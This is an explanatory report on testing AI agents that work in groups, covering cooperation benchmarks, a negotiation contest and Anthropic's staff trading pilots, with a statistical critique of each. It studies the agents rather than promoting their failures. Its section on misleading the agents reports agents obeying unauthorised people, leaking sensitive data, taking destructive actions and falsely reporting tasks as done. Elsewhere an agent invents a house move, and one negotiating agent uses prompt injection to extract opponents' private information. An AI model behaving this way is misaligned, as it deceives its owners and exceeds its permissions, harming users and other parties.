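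Later experiments varied the training partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with partners that followed many different conventions scored higher with human players in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did. But variety in conventions may not be enough. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose varied training partners had all pursued onion soup, the most rewarding recipe. When paired with someone who wanted to make tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions, which made the soups worthless.

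These agents were small neural networks that learned each kitchen from scratch. Language models learn from human text and so start with many human conventions, which should make the problem milder. But the problem doesn't disappear, as the two copies of GPT-3.5 with different driving rules showed.

### The Melting Pot procedure

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, turned cross-play into a standard test. It has three steps:

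1. Developers train a group of agents in one of Melting Pot's small worlds, by any method and for as long as they like.
2. The testers put some of these agents, called focal agents, into the same world with a background population, which consists of agents that the developers have never had access to.
3. The agents play without further training, and the testers calculate the focal agents' average return, meaning the total reward each one collects.

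For m focal agents with returns R₁ to Rₘ, the score is (R₁ + … + Rₘ) / m. If two focal agents earn 30 and 10, the score is 20, whatever the background agents earn.

The testers also train the background agents, but reward them for specific behaviour. In one world, Clean Up, berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Each agent would rather pick berries than clean. Leibo and colleagues built a background agent that cleans only while others are cleaning, which tests whether the focal agents will start cleaning.

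The balance between the two groups matters as well. A maker of self-driving cars, in an example from Leibo and colleagues, cannot know whether its cars will be rare or will make up most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore has several modes:

| Mode | Agents present | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Mostly focal agents, with a few background agents | Whether the focal agents' cooperation survives a few outsiders |
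| Visitor | Mostly background agents, with one or a few focal agents | Whether a newcomer can adapt to the majority's conventions |
| Universalization | Copies of a single focal agent | What happens if everyone behaves like that agent |

Leibo and colleagues tested agents in 21 worlds and about 85 scenarios, and several did well in training but poorly in the test. Some had learned to maximise the whole group's reward instead of their own. In a stag hunt, where cooperating brings a high reward only if the partner cooperates too, these "prosocial" agents scored as well as the selfish ones during training, but with unfamiliar partners their scores fell towards those of an agent acting at random. They had practised only with cooperators and had not learned to protect themselves from partners who didn't cooperate.

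Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones on average, but in Clean Up only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Prosocial agents also usually left the background agents better off, which the main score doesn't measure. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the background population's return too, to indicate how the agents might affect people. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this secondary measure and expands the collection to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios.

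The universalization mode exposed a different weakness. In a world where agents run chemical reactions together, one group had divided the work during training. The group did well, but copies of a single member did badly because that member had learned only part of the job.

### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference that applied a similar procedure to language models. It used five settings:

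| Setting | The agents' problem |
|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Friends prefer different pubs but want to end up together, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices |
| Labour action | Workers gain if enough of them strike, but each loses wages by striking |
| State formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders |
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma |

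Twenty-five teams submitted final entries, all running on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the software around it, such as its memory and planning. They could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the entries on 14 hidden ones with new places, times, group sizes and partners. Some of the hidden partners were uncooperative, so an agent that always trusted others would do worse.

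Smith and colleagues rescaled each result so that 0 was the lowest possible score in that scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to those scenarios.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills it required. Scores were between 10 and 20 percentage points lower where agents needed persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following or the ability to discourage antisocial behaviour. With only five settings, though, it's hard to separate the effect of a skill from the effects of the setting's other features. The organisers labelled every setting except haggling as requiring persuasion, so its apparent effect could reflect anything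 that made haggling easier. Convention following appeared only in the reality show, and coordination only in the pub setting.

The model itself also caused failures. Agents lost track of their goals, said one thing and did another, and sometimes produced meaningless text. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so the average score does not show what current models can do.

The organisers ranked entries by Elo rating, a system from chess in which an agent gains points by beating others. Under the usual formula, an agent with a lead of d points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons. The leading entry had a rating of 1,588 and the baseline 1,477, so the leader should have beaten the baseline about 65% of the time.

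The top five entries and the baseline then played each other. The former leader finished last with a rating of 1,433, below the baseline's 1,459, and the entry previously ranked fourth came first with 1,561. Ratings in both rounds average 1,500, so a drop is normal against stronger opponents, but falling below the baseline is a real reversal. The size of the reversal is uncertain because three other ranking methods placed the former leader fourth and the baseline last. All four methods ranked the same entry first.

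### Groups with more than one model

Every contest entry used Gemma 2, so the contest could not test how different models interact. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network in which two, three or four models each ran an equal share of the agents. They took the agents' personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rotated the models among the personas so they could separate the effects of model and persona.

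Posts by agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted 1.42 times their proportional share of comments, and the model received the most comments in 94% of the runs that included it. Mistral's Magistral-Small was consistently unpopular. The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss and 8.9 when it ran on Magistral.

The models' influence appeared to grow as the mixture widened:

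| Models in the network | Agents | Variation in comments per post explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 30 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

However, as the number of models increased, the networks also grew and the mix of models changed. Of the ten possible pairs of the study's five models, only one contains both gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and least popular. Three of the ten possible trios contain both, and so did every four-model run. Including both extremes more often would increase the share of the variation attributed to the model, even if the number of models had no effect. A fairer comparison would keep 40 agents and both extremes in every run while varying the number of other models.

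The main comparison is also between different mixtures, so it doesn't measure how a mixed network differs from one that runs on a single model. Roytburg and Ippolito found that the model affected popularity through its writing style. Once they accounted for the content of the posts, knowing the model added almost nothing to their predictions. A single-model simulation would miss this effect because its agents would all write in much the same style, and none could gain an advantage from it.

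### The same instructions in 16 languages

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), Fukui, a psychiatrist, ran the same scenario in different languages. Ten agents live in a residential facility under an authority figure and talk for 15 turns while scripted events escalate to sexual coercion and the punishment of anyone who resists. Fukui also varied the proportion of agents, from none to all, that received safety instructions to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people.

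Fukui measured the outcome with an index built from standardised word counts:

index = private monologue + sexual content − protective statements

In the first 150 runs, giving more agents the instructions lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. In a larger study of 16 languages, the instructions lowered the index in eight and raised it or had no effect in the other eight. Fukui also tested three model families. The improvement in English appeared in all three, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

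A higher index doesn't necessarily mean that the agents behaved worse. If the instructions raised protective statements by 0.5 and private monologue by 1, the index would rise by 0.5 with no increase in sexual content. Fukui treats monologue as a sign of withdrawal, but an agent could also be using it to work out how to help. The method is also described inconsistently, with the safety instructions in English throughout according to one passage and translated according to another. If they stayed in English, the Japanese runs also tested a mismatch between the language of the instructions and that of the conversation. The study is therefore a good reason to repeat safety tests in other languages, but not firm evidence that the instructions cause harm in Japanese.

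### How many combinations there are

Suppose a tester wants to try five models, as Roytburg and Ippolito did, in groups of ten, as Fukui did. If only the number of agents on each model matters, the possible line-ups number

(10 + 5 − 1)! / (10! × (5 − 1)!) = 14! / (10! × 4!) = 1,001

If the ten seats have different roles, such as nurse and student, which model fills each seat also matters. There are then 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible arrangements.

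A run with ten agents and 15 turns takes 150 calls to a language model, which would cost $1.20 at the 0.8 cents per call assumed earlier. Running all 1,001 line-ups five times in each of 16 languages would take 80,080 runs and cost about $96,000. Running every arrangement of seats once, in one language, would cost about $11.7 million. Both totals cover a single scenario with one set of prompts, and the tester would have to repeat the runs whenever a provider released a new model.

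### What 300 clean runs show

Testers therefore run a sample. If each run has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the true failure rate were above 1%, 300 runs would have a better than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. With a true rate of 0.5%, all 300 runs would succeed 22% of the time, and a service that handled 10,000 such group interactions a day would still fail about 50 times a day. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

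The calculation also assumes that the tester draws a new scenario at random for every run. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 30 times each. If a scenario either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information about other scenarios, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. By the same reasoning, an agent that succeeded in all 14 hidden scenarios of the Concordia contest could fail in 19% of similar ones. The 19% figure is valid only if the organisers drew the 14 at random from a larger set, but they designed the scenarios to test cooperation.

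### Choosing which scenarios to run

The best way to sample depends on what the tester wants to learn. To estimate a failure rate, the tester draws scenarios at random in proportion to how often they are likely to occur in use. Other ways of drawing at random can give very different results. Picking one of the 1,001 line-ups with equal probability produces a single-model group in about 1 draw in 200, while picking a model at random for each seat produces one in about 1 draw in two million. If companies tend to buy all their agents from one provider, single-model groups will be common in practice, and both methods will sample them too rarely.

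Random sampling can also miss rare but important conditions. A tester can reserve a fixed number of runs for each language or group size, then weight the results by how common each is. Testers can also use a method from software testing and cover every pair of settings at least once. Suppose a test varies the buyer's model (5 options), the seller's model (5), the language (16) and the proportion of agents with safety instructions (5). There are 2,000 combinations, but 80 well-chosen runs include every pair, such as a particular seller's model with Japanese. These runs may still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

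Testers can also look for failures deliberately. Leibo and colleagues trained "exploiters" directly on individual test scenarios to estimate the highest achievable score. A safety tester could use the same technique to train background agents that make the focal agents fail. Each failure would reveal a weakness to fix, but how often the focal agents failed would not indicate their failure rate in ordinary use, because their partners were trained to make them fail.

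Whichever method testers use, developers should not see the final scenarios in advance. Once a team has adjusted its agent to pass them, testers can no longer infer from a pass how the agent would perform across the wider set of scenarios.

A limit on the failure rate applies only to the kinds of scenarios the tester sampled. Suppose 300 clean runs in English show that failures occur less than 1% of the time, but the agents fail in 20% of Japanese conversations, which nobody tested. If half of all conversations are in Japanese, the overall failure rate could be just over 10%. More runs in English would tighten the limit for English but would not reveal the failures in Japanese.

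## Pilots with real people, goods and money

In the simulated markets, researchers decided what each customer wanted and how much it was worth. A pilot involves real people, who have their own wishes, may describe them badly, and have to live with what their agents buy. Anthropic has run two such pilots among its staff, one with second-hand goods and one with books.

### A week of second-hand trading

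Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads marketplace that ran for a week in December 2025. The participants were 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. Each person had $100 to spend, and after the experiment they received a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

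The market was a channel in Slack, a workplace messaging program. Software picked agents at random, and each one picked could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. Unlike the agents in Magentic Marketplace, these had no set protocol for negotiating and haggled in ordinary language. They could not consult their owners, even about the final price. Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way in real use.

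Four copies of the market ran at the same time, with the same people and belongings:

| Run | Model behind each agent | Visible to participants | Deals honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, with equal probability | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, with equal probability | No | No |
| D | Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's leading model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. Participants answered a survey about the results of all four runs before they learned which one counted or how the runs differed. They then met to exchange the goods their agents had traded in run A.

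In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Each deal involved two people, so the average participant took part in 5.4.

Models were randomly assigned to participants only in the runs whose deals were not carried out. The comparison between models therefore involves people's real belongings and wishes but no real exchanges, and nobody lost money by having Haiku as an agent. Participants still had a reason to take all four sets of results seriously, because any of them might have been the one carried out.

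### What the stronger model was worth

Some people own more desirable things than others, so Anthropic compared each person's results in run B with their own results in run C. It estimated the difference between the models from people who had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other. For prices, it compared sales of the same item in different runs. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

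| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received by the seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid by the buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price across all four runs was about $20, so a better agent was worth about 12% or 13% of the price to either the buyer or the seller. In a simpler comparison of the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, the difference was somewhat larger, with Opus getting $3.64 more on average.

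For two items, the price gap between Opus and Haiku was about ten times the average effect. An Opus agent sold a laboratory-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it for $35. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, although the buyer and seller were the same people. Such large gaps are poor guides to what a typical user would gain.

Deals in which Opus sold to Haiku averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, but the two averages may cover different items. The $2.45 estimate compares the same item across runs, so it better measures what a weak buyer's agent costs its owner.

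Even that estimate may reflect more than bargaining skill. The researchers assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding eager buyers, it would have got higher prices without haggling any better. Anthropic acknowledges that its price estimates could be too high for this reason. The estimates also cover only a market where some people had the stronger model, so they don't measure what would happen if everyone had it.

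Anthropic reports ten main tests of this kind, including some about instructions and rankings. When researchers run many tests, a few are likely to look significant by chance. The strictest common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. That gives 0.005 here, and only the difference in completed deals meets it. The price results are more credible than this suggests, because Opus got better prices both when selling and when buying, by similar amounts.

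### Did people notice?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 meant an even deal. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French news article, reports these averages as marks "out of 7", which makes the deals look only moderately fair.

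An average near 4 does not show that individual deals were fair, because one deal that scores 2 and another that scores 6 also average 4, even though both are lopsided. The similar averages rule out a consistent tilt in the ratings, but not a difference in how often deals were unfair.

The survey also asked people to rank the four runs by what they ended up buying and selling. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Anthropic checked this result with a sign test, which counts only the direction of each preference.

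Suppose the model had no influence on people's rankings. Each of the 28 would then be equally likely to prefer either run, as if each had tossed a coin. With C(28, k) as the number of ways to choose k people out of 28, the probability that 17 or more would prefer Opus is

[C(28, 17) + C(28, 18) + … + C(28, 28)] / 2²⁸ = 46,295,513 / 268,435,456 ≈ 0.172

A two-sided test also includes results that favour Haiku just as strongly, which doubles the probability to 0.345. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would happen by chance about a third of the time, so the data are compatible with people not noticing any difference.

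These results are also compatible with a real preference for Opus. The p-value would have fallen below 0.05 only if at least 20 of the 28 people had preferred their Opus run. If 70% of all such people preferred Opus, a sample of 28 would reach 20 only 53% of the time. If the true share were 61%, as in the sample, it would reach 20 only 17% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 40% to nearly 80%. The study would have needed about 170 people who had experienced both models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 61%.

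The satisfaction scores are just as inconclusive. The reported difference of 0.22 points and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +0.7, so people could have been slightly happier with Haiku or noticeably happier with Opus.

Anthropic writes that people with weaker agents "didn't seem to notice", and adds that the experiment wasn't designed to study this in depth. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* omits this caution and says these people "had no idea they were losing out".

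The mixed rankings may have another explanation. At about $2.50 per deal, the loss over five or six deals is around $14. A participant might notice that difference and still prefer the Haiku run because it included a book they had wanted for months. Ranking whole bundles measures what people liked best, so it only indirectly tests whether they noticed the prices. Asking participants to guess which run had used the weaker agent would have been a more direct test.

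Participants had an unusually good chance to notice the difference, because they saw all four outcomes in the survey. An ordinary user sees only the deal that their agent made. If participants really couldn't tell the difference, people in an open market would be even less likely to discover that a better agent would have got them more.

### Telling an agent to bargain hard

One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another worried that his colleagues would see him as a haggler. Anthropic later had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

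Sellers who gave aggressive instructions sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once the researchers accounted for asking prices, the advantage shrank to around $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid $0.56 more than others, a difference that could easily be chance. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether an item sold.

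Instructions could still have an effect that these results failed to detect. The p-values imply that instructions could have changed what buyers paid by anywhere from about $3 less to $4.50 more, a range that includes the $2.45 Opus saved its buyers. The chance of a sale could have fallen by as much as 8 percentage points or risen by as much as 18. People also chose their own bargaining style, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about selling.

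Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article, reports on a study in which Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. Warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. Those negotiations covered simulated employment contracts and leases, where the parties may gain more by finding terms that suit both than they would when bargaining over the price of a bicycle.

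### Trading books

Anthropic's second pilot, described in *Project Swap* (2026), tested how well agents knew the people they represented. Employees at six offices (201 people, according to Clubic) each brought a book to give away. Each talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and their agent then pitched and haggled with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

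Participants also ranked ten books by how much the books interested them, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with their agent's. The score was the percentage of book pairs that the agent put in the same order as the person. For example, if a person ranks four books A, B, C, D and the agent ranks them B, A, D, C, the agent reverses two of the six pairs, A–B and C–D, and scores 67%.

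On average, the agents in the pilot ordered 61% of book pairs correctly, or about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books make. Guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a weak basis for shopping. If an agent swaps one book for another that it ranks higher, and the pair is typical, its owner will disagree with the choice 39% of the time. The agent would do better when swapping its lowest-ranked book for its highest, because large differences in taste are easier to judge.

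Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and less because they traded badly. For example, an agent that wrongly believes its owner loves crime novels could trade well and still get her a book she doesn't want. An agent trades badly if it knows which book she wants but lets another agent have it for no good reason.

With rankings from both people and agents, it is possible to measure these losses for a whole market. The following figures are invented and use a scale on which 1 means that everyone gets their favourite book:

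| How the books are distributed | Average score by people's own rankings |
|---|---|
| The best distribution according to people's own rankings | 0.90 |
| The best distribution according to the agents' rankings | 0.65 |
| The distribution that the agents actually reach | 0.60 |

Even the best distribution scores below 1 because several people may want the same book. The agents' mistaken beliefs account for the fall from 0.90 to 0.65, and their trading for the further fall to 0.60. In such a market, perfect negotiators would recover only 0.05, while agents that knew their owners better could recover up to 0.25, so a longer interview would help more than a better bargaining strategy. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest certifying agents and testing whether an agent has understood its client, much as brokers must pass a licensing exam.

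### Replaying the market

The live market ran only once, so an early meeting between two agents could have determined who got which book. A replay runs a recorded pilot again in simulation with one thing changed, such as the model. Anthropic replayed every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

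Clubic reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, agents told to be ruthless scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while agents on Opus scored 0.12 higher than agents on Haiku. The cooperative agents, half of the total, also had to make sure that everyone left with a book, and they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. The researchers wrote both sets of instructions, whereas participants in Project Deal chose their own agents' style. This makes the comparison between styles fairer, though it covers only two ways of instructing an agent.

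However, the score used Claude's ranking of the books, not the participant's. An agent could therefore get full marks for obtaining the wrong book, as long as Claude believed its owner wanted it. The 0.12 measures how much better Opus was at getting what the agents thought people wanted. Those beliefs matched people's own rankings on only 61% of pairs, so the benefit to the people was probably smaller.

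More replays make it less likely that luck in the trading explains a result. But they reuse the same interviews, books and 201 people, so they cannot show how a different group would have fared. No one took home a book from a replay, so the replays also cannot show whether people would have liked the books they got.

### When people try to mislead the agents

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents in a live laboratory environment, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts and access to a chat service, files and a command line. In both of Anthropic's pilots, by contrast, participants wanted the market to work.

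The resulting paper documents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed sensitive information and took destructive actions. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. People would soon have discovered such a false report in Project Deal, where they met to hand over the goods, but it could go unnoticed for much longer if an agent had promised to cancel a subscription or delete a file.

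The researchers were looking for weaknesses and chose which cases to present, so the paper claims only that such vulnerabilities exist in realistic settings, not that they are common.

Pilots with friendly participants cannot show how agents would fare against fraudsters. Even if none of the 186 deals in Project Deal had involved deception, a company could not use that result to predict what would happen in the first week after fraudsters discovered its agents.

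People have tested the limits of shops run by AI agents. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom talked an agent into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. In Project Vend, an earlier trial in which a Claude model ran a small shop at Anthropic's office, employees goaded the model into selling goods at a substantial loss.

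Anthropic says that its employees tried to make the shopkeeper agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. In Project Deal, by contrast, people could reach someone else's agent only through their own, and they could not change their agent's instructions once trading had begun. These restrictions may have kept the market calm as much as the participants' goodwill did.

Agents can also attack each other without human help during the negotiation. According to Clubic, one of the most effective agents in the contest that Vaccaro analysed used prompt injections to make its opponents reveal private information. A pilot could include such attacks by offering some participants a prize for exploiting other people's agents, if the organisers limited and repaid the losses.

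### What invented preferences leave out

One participant in Project Deal discovered at the exchange that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The simulated customers in Magentic Marketplace own nothing and want exactly what their written requests describe, so the simulation could not have exposed this mistake. It also could not measure how much people leave out of their requests, which Anthropic identified as the main problem in the book market.

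Real participants also wanted things that the designers of a simulated market would be unlikely to include. One woman's agent offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent accepted. During the exchange, one agent blamed its slow reply on a busy time after moving house. Anthropic describes the details in this exchange as confabulated and suspects that the model was playing the part of a person writing online. An invented house move matters more in a pilot than in a simulation, because a real person may believe it and might agree to change a date or a price as a result.

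Another participant let her agent spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls. Under a standard welfare score, the purchase would probably be worth nothing, because she had no use for the balls. But she had asked the agent to buy something for itself, and she may have enjoyed the result.

Researchers can also ask pilot participants whether they would use such a service again. Most of Anthropic's volunteers said they would, and 46% said they would pay for it, but only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. If the 46% refers to those 52, it represents about 24 people, or 35% of all participants. The 17 who didn't finish may have been less enthusiastic than those who did, and saying yes in a colleague's survey is easier than paying a monthly bill.

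### Staff volunteers and a company's own models

The volunteers in Project Deal had things to sell, worked at an AI company and were willing to let a model spend money without first getting their approval. The organisers had given them their $100, and half of all items sold for $12 or less. People less familiar with AI might describe their wishes less clearly, and someone negotiating a lease has more to lose than someone buying a used bicycle.

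The traders were also colleagues who might see each other at lunch the next day, so they had more reason to be generous than strangers would. One participant asked his agent to be nice because of this. None of the sellers were professionals, either. Anthropic warns that companies may learn to design their offers to attract agents' attention, as they already do with human shoppers, and that this may not benefit customers.

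All the trading agents in Project Deal were Claude models. Like the Hanabi agents that trained together, they may have shared habits that another developer's agents would lack.

The researchers also used Claude to interview the participants, to decide who had asked for aggressive bargaining and, in Project Swap, to produce the rankings used to score the trades. If Claude tends to misread a certain kind of person, the same mistake could affect both the agent's behaviour and the measurement of its success. Human readers could check a sample of the interviews, and participants could score the trades with their own rankings.

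Anthropic also sells the models it compared, and the finding that a more powerful model gets better deals gives customers a reason to pay for one. This isn't evidence that the company distorted its results, and it also published the less flattering possibility that people with cheaper models lose out without knowing it. But an outside group could repeat the experiment without this commercial interest and include models from several developers.

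Neither pilot was large enough to show what happens when agents handle much of a city's trade. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 between the two reports, cited Project Deal as a beginning and said the company was still very uncertain about how agents would interact at scale.

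## Designing a pilot when agents affect one another's results

Anthropic estimated the value of a stronger model in second-hand trading from markets where many other people had a weaker one. A company considering giving everyone the stronger model needs a different estimate, because some of the measured gain came at other traders' expense.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to a treatment group or a control group and compares the groups' average results. In a trial of a blood-pressure drug, one patient's pill doesn't change another patient's blood pressure, so the control group shows what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug. This reasoning assumes no interference, which *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) defines as each participant's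 result depending only on that participant's own treatment.

Bargaining agents affect one another's results in at least two ways. If an agent gets $3 more for a seller, a buyer pays $3 more. Agents also compete for the same goods, so an agent that secures a bicycle for its owner leaves someone else without it. The control group may then do worse than if nobody had received the treatment.

Holtz and colleagues use a simple model that separates these influences. With the letters changed for clarity, person i's result is:

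Yᵢ = aᵢ + D × Zᵢ + S × qᵢ + chance

Here aᵢ is what the person would get if nobody received the treatment. Zᵢ is 1 for a treated person and 0 for anyone else, and qᵢ is the share of the person's competitors or trading partners who receive the treatment. The model contains three effects:

- The direct effect, D, is the change from treating one person while everyone else's treatment stays the same.
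- The spillover effect, S × q, is the change in a person's result when a share q of the others receives the treatment.
- The total effect, D + S, is the difference between treating everyone and treating nobody.

In an ordinary trial inside one large market, treated and untreated people face almost the same q. When researchers subtract one group's average from the other's, the spillover S cancels out and only the direct effect D remains. If D is 5 and S is −4, researchers would measure a gain of 5, although treating everyone would produce a gain of 1.

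### If everyone had the stronger model

In Project Deal, a seller with Opus instead of Haiku earned $2.68 more per item, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68 − $2.45, or $0.23.

A person who sells one item and buys another would gain $5.13 (2.68 + 2.45) by being the only one to switch to Opus. If everyone switched, the person would receive $0.23 more for the item sold and pay $0.23 more for the item bought, so the gain would be zero. In the model's terms, D is 5.13 and S is −5.13. The individual comparison correctly estimates the advantage of having a better agent than other people, but it does not measure the benefit of giving everyone that agent.

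The $0.23 is uncertain. The published p-values imply standard errors of about $1.20 for sellers and $1.00 for buyers, so if the two estimates are independent, the average price could fall by almost $3 or rise by more than $3. The calculation also assumes that a strong seller's agent gains as much against a strong buyer's agent as against a weak one, and Anthropic never ran a market in which everyone had Haiku. But whatever happens to the price, one side gains exactly what the other loses, so price changes alone cannot make the traders better off as a group.

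Additional deals could benefit the group as a whole, since both parties usually gain from a trade. People completed 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku, but some of these may have replaced deals that other agents would have made. If all of them had been additional, moving from a half-Opus market to an all-Opus one would have added 69 × 2.07 × 0.5 / 2, or about 36 deals. The four runs produced 782 deals, including 186 in run A, one of the two all-Opus runs. For the all-Opus runs to average 36 more deals than the mixed runs, run D, the other all-Opus run, would have needed about 241 deals, 55 more than run A under the same rules. That could have happened by chance, but it seems more likely that some of the extra deals replaced deals other people would have made.

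### Randomising whole markets

Organisers can estimate the total effect by giving everyone in some markets the strong model and everyone in the others the weak one. If the markets are fully separate, nobody trades with a person in the other condition.

This design loses precision because people in the same market share its luck, as customers in a simulated market do. The intraclass correlation, r, measures how similar results are within a market. It is 0 if people in the same market are no more alike than people in different ones, and 1 if their results are identical. With m people in each market, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

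design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With 69 people per market and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 68 × 0.05, or 4.4. The 69 people therefore provide about as much information as 69 / 4.4, or 16, independent people. Enlarging the market to 1,000 people would raise this only to about 20, and the limit for a market of any size at this correlation is 1 / 0.05, or 20.

Suppose organisers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. If people's results were independent, the organisers would need about 175 people in each condition, or 350 in total. With markets of 69 people, the size of Anthropic's office market, they would need at least 12 markets per condition, or 24 markets and 1,656 people in total.

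### How much interference distorted an Airbnb trial

Large online marketplaces rarely divide into separate markets, but their operators can group sellers that compete closely. Holtz and colleagues did this with about 2.6 million homes on Airbnb from 16 to 21 March 2019. They sorted similar homes into clusters of up to 1,000, using records of which homes people had viewed in the same search session. The trial raised the fee guests paid for homes in the treatment group and lowered it for those in the control group.

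To measure interference, the researchers ran two versions of the trial at once. In a randomly chosen quarter of the clusters, they assigned each home a fee separately. In the other 5,960 clusters, they gave every home in a cluster the same fee.

The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per home when the researchers randomised homes individually, but by 0.277 when they randomised clusters. The difference is 19.76% of the individual estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 29%. Holtz and colleagues suggest that guests who saw a mixture of fees switched from the more expensive homes to the cheaper ones. An individual comparison counts each switch twice, as a booking lost by one group and gained by the other, even though the total hasn't changed.

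The true distortion is probably larger than 20%, because guests could still compare homes from different clusters. A 2020 preprint of the study, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues' *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, gave a higher estimate of 32.60%. The preprint also reports a second trial, which changed the prices that Airbnb suggested to hosts. The estimated distortion in that trial was 54.16%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

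Clustering substantially reduced precision even at this scale. The clustered part of the fee trial contained three times as many homes as the other part, yet its standard error was nearly the same, at 0.012 compared with 0.013.

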